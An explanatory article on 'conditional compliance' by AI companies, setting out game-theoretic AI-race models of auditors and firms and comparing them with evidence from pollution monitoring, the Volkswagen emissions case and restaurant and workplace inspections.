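# Conditional compliance by AI companies: safety that depends on visible enforcement

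## What is conditional compliance?

Conditional compliance is a strategy in which an AI company spends money or time on safety measures only when it sees that a regulator or auditor could detect their absence. A regulator is a public authority, and an auditor is a private body that checks companies against government targets. The measures might be tests for dangerous capabilities before a release, tighter security around a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or a delay while engineers fix a fault. In a race between developers, the lost time may matter more than the money.

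The idea in this form comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) examined regulatory markets, a proposal under which governments set safety targets and require AI companies to hire private regulators to show that they meet them. They asked how a government should pay these regulators, and warned that companies would probably learn to match their conduct to the effort the regulators put in. In the journal version, also titled *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), they recast the private regulators as auditors and kept most of the argument. Both versions are theoretical models of what companies would do if they weighed gains and losses in a certain way. Neither includes data on how real AI companies respond to audits, so conditional compliance is a hypothesis about how firms behave.

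### Three companies, two auditors

The model allows a company three strategies. An always safe company (AS in the papers) takes the safety measures regardless of its auditor, and an always unsafe company (AU) never takes them. A conditionally safe company (VS) takes them only if it observes that its auditor has invested in good vetting. A strong auditor has paid for the tools and talent to evaluate the newest systems, and a weak auditor has not.

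| Company | Facing a strong auditor | Facing a weak auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Safe | Safe |
| Always unsafe | Unsafe, with a good chance of exposure | Unsafe, with little or no chance of exposure |
| Conditionally safe | Safe | Unsafe, with little or no chance of exposure |

While the auditor is strong, a company that is always safe and one that is conditionally safe run the same tests, pass the same audits and earn the same profits. Bova leaves the conditional strategy out of the table of company payoffs because, once the auditor's quality is fixed, it "performs identically to one of the other strategies".

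A good safety record under strong enforcement is therefore no evidence of whether a company is conditionally safe or always safe. Suppose an observer initially thinks a well-behaved company is equally likely to be either. After ten years of faultless conduct under a strong auditor, the observer should still think so, because both kinds of company would have behaved faultlessly. A year of weak enforcement would be far more informative because a conditionally safe company would lapse, but the auditor would also be least able to notice the lapse that year.

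Similarly, a conditionally safe company under a weak auditor behaves the same way as an always unsafe one. A government that discovers unsafe conduct after years of weak oversight therefore cannot tell from the conduct alone whether better audits would stop it.

Companies can also change strategy. The model has 50 companies and 50 auditors, who occasionally try something new and otherwise tend to copy peers who earn more. As long as auditors stay strong, always safe and conditionally safe companies earn the same, so the mix of the two strategies drifts by chance. (With equal earnings, a single company that switches has a 1 in 50 chance of all the others eventually adopting its strategy.) An industry could therefore move from conditional to unconditional safety, or back, with no outward sign. Bova finds that where cutting corners is profitable, even companies that had settled on being always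 safe return to unsafe development once auditors give up.

### Conduct that is easy to mistake for it

Some companies tie their safety measures to what rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which presents an earlier model of the AI race, also includes a strategy called conditionally safe, but there the developer is safe in the first round and afterwards copies what its competitor did in the round before. Real policies contain similar conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists "competitor-contingent commitments" in an appendix to its voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own development until it can. If it has a clear lead,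 it will delay until it can make such a case itself or comes to believe that it has lost the lead. By contrast, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reserved the company's right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI acknowledged the change publicly and judged that it did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm.

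The two patterns differ if the regulator disappears while every rival stays safe, because a conditional complier then lapses but a company that copies its rivals stays safe. The patterns can also reinforce each other. If audits weaken and one conditional complier starts cutting corners, a company that copies its rivals will follow a round later, even though it doesn't respond to audits. Users can have conditional strategies too. In the model in *Trust or Check?* (2026), some users decide whether to keep adopting and monitoring an AI system based on its developer's earlier behavior, while developers are simply safe or unsafe.

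Other firms comply because they expect enforcement, even though they never see it. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, call this implicit general deterrence. A firm learns of a rule, assumes that breaking it carries a penalty and obeys, much as a driver in an unfamiliar country obeys the posted speed limit. Such a firm might not change its conduct even if the regulator lost half its staff and inspected less often, whereas a conditional complier reacts to the enforcement it observes.

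The same article describes a group closer to conditional compliance. Chester Bowles, who ran the US price-control office during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of people would comply with any regulation and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would comply as long as the authorities caught and punished the 5 percent. Their motive is assurance that cheats will not get ahead, rather than fear of getting caught, but their compliance still depends on enforcement they can see. A company like this would count as conditionally compliant, because the definition is based on what a company does, whatever its motives.

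Conduct may also differ between places because the law differs. In January 2026, after protests over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would block the generation of images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a statement reproduced by the German broadcaster DW. Under this policy, xAI would follow different rules in different countries. Evidence of conditional compliance would need to show different conduct in places that have the same rule but differ in the authorities' power to enforce it. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported for the Associated Press that the editing tool was still available to free users the morning after the announcement, which shows a gap between announcement and practice but not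 its cause.

It also matters whether a practice is legally required or voluntary, because a company that drops a voluntary practice may be reacting to many things other than the state of enforcement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, while a separate document covers internal practices that go beyond the law.

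Compliance on paper is probably the hardest of these to recognise from outside. A company can write policies, appoint officers and file reports without doing the safety work, whereas a conditional complier facing a strong auditor does the work. Whether an auditor can tell the difference depends on the kind of audit. Bova, drawing on a UK government review, describes three kinds. Governance audits check that a company follows procedures and principles, empirical audits measure what a deployed system does to users and society, and technical audits look for the ways a system can fail. Governance audits are the most common in current regulation, but only empirical and technical audits give direct evidence about the system, and they can be very expensive. An auditor who only reads policies is weak, however often he visits. A conditional complier that understood this would supply the policies and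 skip the work, so under weak auditing the two patterns can become the same.

Not every gap between policy and practice is a strategy, though. Thornton and colleagues point to research in which many violations happen because individual employees or sub-units neglect or misunderstand rules that management meant seriously. While companies report on themselves, outsiders will struggle to tell strategic gaps from those caused by neglect or misunderstanding. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review of Anthropic's policy by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the company's new risk reports but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

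### What a company can see of enforcement

In the model, auditors choose their quality first and companies see the choice perfectly. A real company has to infer that quality from the evidence available. It can look at the regulator's budget and headcount, whether the staff have worked on advanced AI systems, and what tools and access to models they have. It knows how often inspectors have visited its offices and how searching their questions were. It can also read about fines and prosecutions of other companies, and notice whether auditors or journalists exposed each scandal.

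An enforcer's money and staff are reasonable but imperfect clues to how likely it is to catch violations. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats the discovery of offences as a kind of production, in which more public spending on police, courts and specialised equipment makes it easier to find and convict offenders. Penalties against others are a patchier signal. Thornton and colleagues telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 firms and asked about eight penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced against companies in their industries in 2000. Only 42 percent recognised the case from their own industry, although 89 percent could identify some enforcement action against another firm, and 63 percent said their firm had taken some compliance step after hearing of such cases.

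News of inspections may spread further by word of mouth than news of penalties. In a survey by Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, 38 percent of companies said they had made changes in the previous three years after hearing about inspections, compared with 14 percent after hearing about penalties on other firms. The difference may arise because penalties are rarer, and both surveys rely on what firms report about themselves. Most of the sites in the national survey had fewer than 100 employees. A large AI developer with lawyers and a policy staff could well follow its regulators more closely than a small electroplating shop.

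A conditional complier responds to the enforcement effort it observes, which can differ from the actual effort. A capable auditor will not deter such a company if nobody notices its work, while an incapable auditor that looks impressive might deter it for a while.

### Reasoning back from the last move

The economic theory of deterrence underlies the idea of conditional compliance. The Encyclopedia of Law and Economics counts Becker's 1968 essay among the first works to apply economics to crime and law enforcement. Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources, so a higher probability of conviction or a more severe punishment reduces the number of offences.

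For a company, the corresponding probability is the detection rate, the chance that an unsafe company gets caught. Multiplying it by the penalty gives the expected penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping a set of safety tests saves $10 million and the fine is $40 million. At a detection rate of 10 percent, the expected penalty is $4 million, so the company comes out ahead by skipping the tests. At 60 percent, it is $24 million, and skipping them loses money. The company's best choice changes at 25 percent. (This holds for a company that cares only about the average result. As Becker shows, people who like or dislike risk respond differently to a likely small penalty and an unlikely large one, even if the averages match.) A conditional complier is a company that repeats this calculation whenever it learns something new about the detection rate.

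In Becker's account, a public authority chooses how much to spend on catching offenders. Bova and colleagues add an auditor that has its own interests and finds good auditing expensive. Each side's best choice then depends on the other's. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could gain by changing only their own. If the auditor is weak and skipping safety brings a large enough head start, it can be an equilibrium for every company to be unsafe, because a company that became safe on its own would fall behind. If the auditor is strong, the equilibrium may be for every company to be safe.

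The auditor moves first, so game theorists would solve the game by starting with the company's decision and working back, a method called backward induction. The company does better to be safe when its auditor is strong and unsafe when its auditor is weak, and the conditional strategy is the plan to act accordingly. The auditor can foresee this plan, so in choosing its own quality it is in effect choosing between a safe industry and an unsafe one. It will pick whichever leaves it better off, which depends on how the government pays it. This method assumes that everyone has a good deal of foresight, and the main results come instead from the model in which companies and auditors imitate successful peers. Bova grants that large AI companies may plan ahead more and imitate less than they do in that model.

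A company can comply conditionally without acting in bad faith. It does so only when the auditor's quality determines whether safety is the better choice for the company. If skipping safety is more profitable even under a strong auditor, the company will always be unsafe. If a disaster is so likely, and would harm the company so much, that safety is more profitable even with nobody watching, the company will always be safe and the auditor is unnecessary. The width of the range between these cases depends on how much a company gains by skipping safety and how much it stands to lose.

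## Why would an AI company let its safety depend on the regulator?

The simplest explanation is that a company takes safety measures when they cost less than the expected penalty for skipping them. That cost includes lost time, which can change an AI developer's decision. Suppose the $10 million tests in the earlier example also delay a release by a month, and the month is worth $50 million in sales (another invented figure). Safety then costs $60 million, so the company would skip the tests even if it were certain to be caught, because the fine is only $40 million.

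This rule assumes that a month's delay always hurts the company equally. In a race, the delay hurts it little if every competitor is running the same tests, but a great deal if one of them isn't, so the company has to consider its rivals as well as its auditor.

### The race model

In the race model that Han and colleagues published in 2019, now usually called DSAIR (for "domain supremacy through an AI race"), two companies compete to reach some AI capability first. Safe development takes W rounds. The company that finishes first wins a prize, B, and the two split it if they tie. In every round they also share a smaller benefit, b, from the products they sell, and a safe company pays c for its precautions. An unsafe company pays nothing for precautions and moves faster by a factor of s, the speed advantage, so it finishes in W/s rounds. But a company that always skips safety has a probability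 p_r, the disaster risk, of losing everything it has earned, and a company that skips safety half the time faces half that risk.

The prize per round, B/W, is the prize divided by the number of rounds. A prize of 10,000 in a race of 100 rounds gives 100 per round, far more than the values Han and colleagues set for b (4) and c (1). If the same prize is a million rounds away, B/W falls to 0.01, so speed hardly matters and companies depend on income from their current products. A developer that expects a decisive advance within a few years is in something like the short race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

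In the original model, an unsafe company may be exposed and lose its product income for that round. In a short race this makes almost no difference. Han and colleagues found the same result even when the company lost its product income for many rounds after exposure, because the 4 it earns from products is small beside the 100 from the prize. Bova therefore made the penalty stronger. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to a fraction of the safe speed, which puts the prize itself at risk.

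### A worked example

Bova's main example has a prize per unit of time of 100, a safety cost of 1, a speed advantage of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6. A strong auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time and slows it to half the safe speed. A weak auditor never catches anyone. The product income b is small enough to ignore.

With a weak auditor, two safe companies each have an even chance of winning the prize. That chance is worth 50 on average, or 49 after each pays 1 for precautions. If one company cuts corners, it is sure to finish first, and it finishes 1.5 times as fast, so the prize is worth 150 per unit of time. It keeps the prize with a probability of only 0.4, which brings its average to 60. Its safe rival wins nothing and still pays for precautions, so it ends up with −1. If both cut corners, each can expect half of 60, or 30.

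Under a strong auditor, an unsafe company with a safe rival still earns 60 on average when it escapes detection. When it is caught, it moves at half its rival's speed and no longer risks a disaster in the model. It then has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so it earns 33.3 on average. Weighted by the detection rate, the average of these two payoffs is 44. The same method gives the other figures.

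| The company | Its rival | Earnings with no detection | Earnings at a detection rate of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 49 | 49 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60 | 44 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30 | 25.2 |

With no detection, a company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 60 instead of 49 if the rival is safe, and 30 instead of −1 if the rival is unsafe. Both companies therefore choose to be unsafe and get 30 each, although they would each get 49 if both were safe. With strong detection, a company does better by being safe whatever its rival does. The profit motive is therefore enough to explain conditional compliance.

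The largest change in the table is in the third row, where a safe company with an unsafe rival goes from −1 to 39 because the auditor now catches the rival more often than not. An unsafe company in the same position changes much less, falling from 30 to 25.2. So the auditor affects a company that expects its rivals to cheat mainly by protecting it from them, and less by making it afraid of getting caught. This resembles the position of most of the people in Chester Bowles's estimate, who would comply as long as the authorities dealt with the cheats.

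A company does better by skipping safety if the detection rate is below about 0.41 against a safe rival, or 0.43 against an unsafe one. Against a safe rival, skipping safety raises the company's payoff from 49 to 60, a gain of 11, but getting caught lowers it from 60 to 33.3, a loss of 26.7. The threshold of 0.41 is the gain divided by the loss, which is the simple rule again with the race included. Only 1 of the 11 is money saved on precautions, and the other 10 come from getting ahead.

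With a threshold like this, a good deal of enforcement can have no visible effect. Raising the detection rate from 0.05 to 0.35 doesn't change the company's best choice, but raising it from 0.38 to 0.45 reverses it.

The threshold also depends on what happens to a company caught cheating. If the auditor could bar it from the race, a detection rate of about 0.18 would be enough to deter it from cheating on a safe rival. If the auditor only brought it back to the safe speed, no detection rate would be enough, because the company would still have an even chance of the prize, worth 50, and would have saved the cost of precautions. Bova considers both cases but prefers one between them, arguing that governments find it very hard to remove a company from a market where it has a strong foothold.

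### The dilemma zone

In the example, every company would be better off if all were safe, yet each chooses to be unsafe. The dilemma zone is the range of disaster risk and speed advantage for which this holds. The same payoffs, without the small terms b and c, give its boundaries.

The lower boundary is the point at which companies as a group start to prefer safety. Two safe companies get half the prize each. Two unsafe companies get half the prize s times as fast, but keep it only with probability 1 − p_r. Safety is better for the group when s(1 − p_r) is less than 1, which is to say when

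p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For the upper boundary one has to know what companies will actually do. Han and colleagues use a criterion called risk dominance, which asks which strategy earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In a large population whose members copy their more successful peers, that strategy is the likelier to take over. A safe company gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets s(1 − p_r) times the whole prize from a safe rival and half as much from an unsafe one, which adds up to three halves. Safety wins the comparison when 3s(1 − p_r) is less than 1, or

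p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The dilemma zone runs from a disaster risk of 0.33 to 0.78 when the speed advantage is 1.5. At lower risks, companies cut corners and earn more as a group by doing so, while at higher risks they tend to settle on safety without an auditor.

However, companies may not choose to be safe even when the risk of disaster is high. At a disaster risk of 0.9, a company with an unsafe rival earns 7.5 by being unsafe and −1 by being safe, so when every company is unsafe, none gains by becoming safe alone. In the model, the industry leaves this state only because companies occasionally try a different strategy.

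(Both versions of Bova's paper print these conditions the wrong way round. They use p, the probability that no disaster happens, and require it to be greater than 1/s and 1/(3s) when it should be less. They also leave out the factor s from the earnings of a company that is unsafe alone, which would give it 40 instead of 60 and remove its reason to cheat on a safe rival. The original model has both right, as do Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, who restate it before turning to voluntary agreements. Bova's own example falls in the dilemma zone only with the signs corrected.)

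A disaster risk of a third is very high, but the lower boundary of the zone depends heavily on the speed advantage. If skipping safety makes a company only 1.1 times as fast, the zone runs from 0.09 to 0.70, so even a modest risk creates the dilemma. If it makes the company four times as fast, the zone runs from 0.75 to 0.92. For large language models, Bova guesses a risk around 50 percent and a speed advantage around 4, purely as an illustration. That falls below the zone, so auditing would mostly slow companies down for little benefit. The conclusion depends on both numbers, and nobody has measured either well.

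More competitors weaken each company's incentive to be safe. Han and colleagues find that, at a speed advantage of 1.5, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 with two companies to 0.94 with five. With more companies, it is more likely that at least one cuts corners and wins, so a safe company can expect to gain less.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The companies in the model are identical, and each is as likely to meet one rival as another. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, relaxed the second assumption by placing companies on a network where they compete only with their neighbours. On a regular grid, where every company has the same number of rivals, almost nothing changed. On networks where a few companies have very many rivals and most have only a few, unsafe conduct fell across nearly the whole range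 of risks and speeds, which also reduced the need for regulation. That is encouraging, since real markets are also uneven. But the companies in these simulations differ only in which rivals they face. They all have the same costs and speed, so we can't infer from this result how a developer with ten times its rivals' computing power would behave.

When Bova modelled a market of around 10 AI companies instead of 50, the companies' conduct was more erratic and payments to auditors did less to make them safe. The smaller market is probably more realistic, because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced systems.

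Conditional compliance depends most on the assumption that companies see the auditor's effort perfectly. A company that can't tell strong auditors from weak ones, and knows only how common each kind is, will act on the average detection rate. With the numbers in the example and a safe rival, it will be safe if it thinks that at least 69 percent of auditors are strong, and unsafe otherwise. It may therefore stay safe under a weak auditor or cut corners under a strong one, because its conduct no longer depends on which kind it actually has.

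The last assumption is that a disaster hurts only the company that caused it. Han and colleagues tested a version in which rivals also lose some or all of their earnings, and in the short race the boundaries of the dilemma zone did not change. This is because a safe company racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has little left to lose. In Bova's version, a disaster hurts the whole AI market, for example through a government backlash. The dilemma zone grows in that version because disasters are more likely, but companies are also easier to deter.

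Neither variation counts harm to the public, so "better for all" in the dilemma zone means better for all the companies. At a disaster risk of 0.2, two unsafe companies earn 60 each and two safe ones 49, so being unsafe counts as the better outcome in the basic model. People outside the industry who would suffer in the disaster might well disagree. Bova also tried adding harm to outsiders, and found that auditing does much more good once that harm reaches about 20 percent of the benefits of having the new AI early. If the harm is large enough, the worry about overregulation largely disappears. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a position below the dilemma zone as a reason not to intervene.

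### Reasons to be safe with nobody watching

Companies may have reasons for safety that have nothing to do with auditors. In the worked example, with no detection, a company gains 11 by skipping safety if its rival is safe and 31 if its rival is unsafe. For the company to choose safety anyway, its other motives together must be worth more than that gain, which is between a tenth and a third of the prize.

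They can also help without being enough by themselves. If they are worth 5 to a company, the detection rate needed to keep it safe drops from 0.41 to 0.225 when its rival is safe, but only from 0.43 to 0.36 when its rival is unsafe. So a company with some conscience and a mediocre auditor may behave well, as long as its rivals do.

The most obvious motive for holding back is the risk to the company itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when this risk alone would make profit-seeking companies hold back. Their model has no regulator, only two companies that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, slower than full speed. Danger arises only when the leading company gets ahead of the safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

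The outcome depends on how the rate of disasters compares with the profit a company gives up by slowing down. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the disaster rate, suitably averaged over a race, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain restraint and racing is an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these two thresholds, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

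One of their examples falls in this middle range. A company with a small lead considers slowing down to the pace of safety research. If its rival will also slow down after catching up, the leader gains by slowing down. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep both companies racing.

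Private risk would therefore be enough to sustain restraint when disaster is likely and would ruin the company, and when the company is patient enough to care about profits far in the future. Faster safety research also helps, because companies then give up less by slowing down to match it. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, unless the disaster rate is high enough to sustain it anyway. If companies can hide new models for a time, one that abandons restraint can build a lead before its rival responds.

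These arguments assume that the people running AI companies respond to risk in the mathematically optimal way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people recruited online raced in pairs, each playing a company. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and earned more in that round. But a player who won or tied could then lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. According to the researchers' analysis, the best strategy is to start unsafe when the maximum is 60 percent and safe when it is 90 percent, but players made unsafe moves equally often in both groups.

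Their rivals' behaviour predicted the players' choices much better. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move after the other player had just made one. They also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, though that result was statistically fragile, and the researchers had planned neither analysis in advance. People playing online for small sums are very different from a company's board, but the experiment still gives a reason not to rely on a company to restrain itself merely because it would be harmed too.

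Liability adds the harm that others suffer to the company's costs. This would give the company enough reason to be safe without a regulator if victims could trace the harm to the company, courts awarded the full amount and the company could pay. If victims can trace only one harm in four, courts have to award four times the harm to have the same effect. After a catastrophe, the company could not pay the full amount, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Liability also depends on detection, since someone has to connect the harm with its cause afterwards, but that may be easier than finding a skipped test beforehand.

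Customers punish companies for faults they notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Competition then pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would be best for their joint profits, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and wins business from the others. The developer may spend too little, because it gains from safety only through the fees it negotiates, which don't cover the full value of a safer model. Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday faults and excludes catastrophic risks. Pressure from customers would therefore be enough for frequent, visible faults when customers know whom to blame and can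 go elsewhere, but a strong auditor is needed most for other faults.

Staff know far more about a company's safety practices than customers do, and often more than any auditor. Advocates of AI safety often work inside AI companies, as Bova points out in arguing against setting auditors and companies at odds. These employees could keep a company safe if they knew which measures it was skipping, were prepared to refuse or resign, and were so hard to replace that losing them would hurt the company more than the added speed helped it. These conditions are hard to meet, and harder still when rivals are unsafe, because the company then gains more by cutting corners and its staff have fewer safe employers to go to.

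A founder who controls the company and cares enough about safety can accept lower profits, for as long as investors and the company's competitive position allow. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which founders these are. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. People who put safety first would do this, but so would people who care only about profit, if they believed they were in the dilemma zone, where each company earns 49 when all are safe and 30 when none are. Such a company would gain from a strong auditor and might sincerely campaign for one, but it would still cut corners on safety for as long as the auditor was weak.

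## Do firms in other industries behave better when they are watched?

The race model gives reasons why a company might make its safety depend on its auditor, but it can't show that real companies do. Older industries offer some evidence, because governments have inspected factories, cars and kitchens for decades. The most useful comparison is between the same firm's behavior under the same rule when it is watched and when it isn't. This is hard to study because usually nobody takes readings during the unwatched times. Inspectors also tend to go where they already suspect trouble, so inspected firms can look worse than others even if inspections improve them. A few researchers have found ways around these problems.

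### Air pollution on unmonitored days

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) relies on how the United States measures air quality. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particles in the air. Counties that exceed them can lose almost all federal approval for highway projects, and their factories face more inspections and higher fines. To save money, many monitoring sites sample only one day in six, which costs about $21,000 a year instead of $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling dates before each year begins, so a county knows on any given day whether the monitor will run.

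To get readings on days when the EPA doesn't sample, Zou used a NASA satellite that estimates the amount of particles in the air from how much sunlight they scatter and absorb. It passes over at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not the EPA is sampling. Near 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties, from 2001 to 2013, particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on sampling days than on other days. That is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

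Weather and business habits are unlikely to explain the gap, because hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites, most of them on the six-day calendar, that measured hazardous pollutants with no legal limit. In both cases, nobody had a reason to time pollution around the sampling schedule. When a six-day site shut down, the gap around it disappeared.

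The average gap was small, but it was more than 7 percent when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit. There was no gap when they had been far below it. After a monitoring site shut down, pollution rose on the former sampling days and barely changed on the others, so the monitor had made the air cleaner only on the days when it was running.

It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA judges counties, and local governments know the previous month's readings, while a factory rarely would. Zou found that on sampling days, local governments were 10 percent more likely to begin a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy, but the sampling schedule accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Firms may also have contributed. Large gaps were more common in counties with a lot of wood-product manufacturing, where plants use only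 about 60 percent of their capacity and can more easily move work from one day to another. A coal plant that runs around the clock can't do that cheaply. Zou did not observe individual factories, so the study is strong evidence that regulated parties respond to a known schedule but only indirect evidence about companies.

More frequent sampling seems to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was under 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found a response at those far from any daily monitor.

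A local government that runs its own air-quality monitors can also switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down on days when the local government had forecast bad air. They examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters that fitted this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Volkswagen

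Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), the company's engineers began work in 2006 on a diesel engine for the US market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a harmful group of exhaust gases, were about to take effect. When they realised they could not meet the limits with a car that enough customers would buy, they decided to cheat the test. In the official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a speed pattern published by the government. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

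Some cars developed hardware faults, which the engineers thought might be caused by the strain of running in the clean mode. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in the road mode and switched to the clean mode only when the software detected a test. The new version also used the angle of the steering wheel to help detect tests. The engineers told regulators and customers that the update dealt with durability and emissions problems.

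Outsiders discovered the gap by measuring the same cars in two places. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test diesel cars on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars fitted with portable instruments and driven over five routes in California, which covered highways, cities and hilly rural roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on hilly rural roads.

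The two worst cars both passed the official test at a California state laboratory. They emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, about half the limit and a little over a third of it. The first car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. Engines usually emit more NOx when cold, and only the laboratory test included a cold start, so one might have expected lower figures on the road. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and limited their conclusions to the three cars. The university's news service, WVU Today, identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

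California's regulator and the EPA then questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months, while its employees offered technical explanations that implied no wrongdoing. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015. The settlements covered about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $2.8 billion in criminal and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. It had already agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, for a total of $20 billion, or about $34,000 per car. By May 2025, when a German court convicted four former managers of fraud (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*), the company's fines and compensation had passed €33 billion, according to Euronews (2025). If cheating was worth $3,000 per car to the company (an invented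 figure), a 9 percent chance of paying $34,000 would have been enough to make it unprofitable. The people responsible must have thought the chance was smaller, failed to foresee the size of the bill, or never made the calculation.

Volkswagen was closer to always unsafe than to a conditional complier, although its cars were clean only under test. In Bova's model, a company facing a strong auditor can either be safe or risk being caught. Volkswagen could also spend money on lowering the detection rate. Its regulators had laboratories, staff and the power to impose enormous penalties, so a company judging them by their visible effort would have called them strong. Yet their test was so predictable that a car's software could recognise it. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for such software, and one of the settlements required the company to test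 its cars on the road with the type of instrument that had exposed it.

A difference between a car's emissions in the test and on the road does not by itself prove cheating. In July 2026 a UK judge rejected most of the main allegations that Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and the Peugeot and Citroën brands had used unlawful "defeat devices", according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The judge held that the term covers only devices meant to sense the test and make the emission controls work differently in response. Carmakers argue that the controls may legitimately work differently under certain conditions. The claimants' lawyers said this reading was narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe and were considering an appeal.

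### Inspections with and without warning

In Las Vegas, a health inspector may visit several restaurants in the same casino, hotel or shopping mall on one trip. The first gets no warning, but the others may hear that the inspector is in the building. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2021) compared each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its own results when it was inspected later. When a restaurant came first, inspectors gave it 21 percent more demerits and cited it for 31 percent more critical violations.

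Makofske (2019), in *Inspection regimes and regulatory compliance*, studied the same question in Los Angeles County and found a smaller difference. Surprise inspections there detected 7.75 percent more violations, and 16.3 percent more of the most severe kind, according to the 2018 working paper.

These gaps are much larger than the one in air pollution, perhaps because one person can control a whole kitchen but not a whole county's air. They also show that a business needs little notice to prepare for an inspection. A cook can put food back in the refrigerator within minutes but can't replace a broken refrigerator that fast, so the faults that predictable inspections miss should mostly be ones that are quick to correct.

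Some of the difference could come from the inspectors, who may look less carefully at the fourth kitchen than at the first. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that in Florida's records from 2003 to 2010, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than those who had been there before. They attribute this partly to inspectors paying more attention on their first visit, and partly to restaurants learning what a particular inspector cares about and complying with that. The restaurants' response is a narrow form of conditional compliance, in which a business follows the rules its usual inspector checks and neglects others.

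In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) tested whether inspections do any lasting good, which the evidence above does not show. They compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) testified to a US House committee that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, with no detectable harm to sales, employment or survival.

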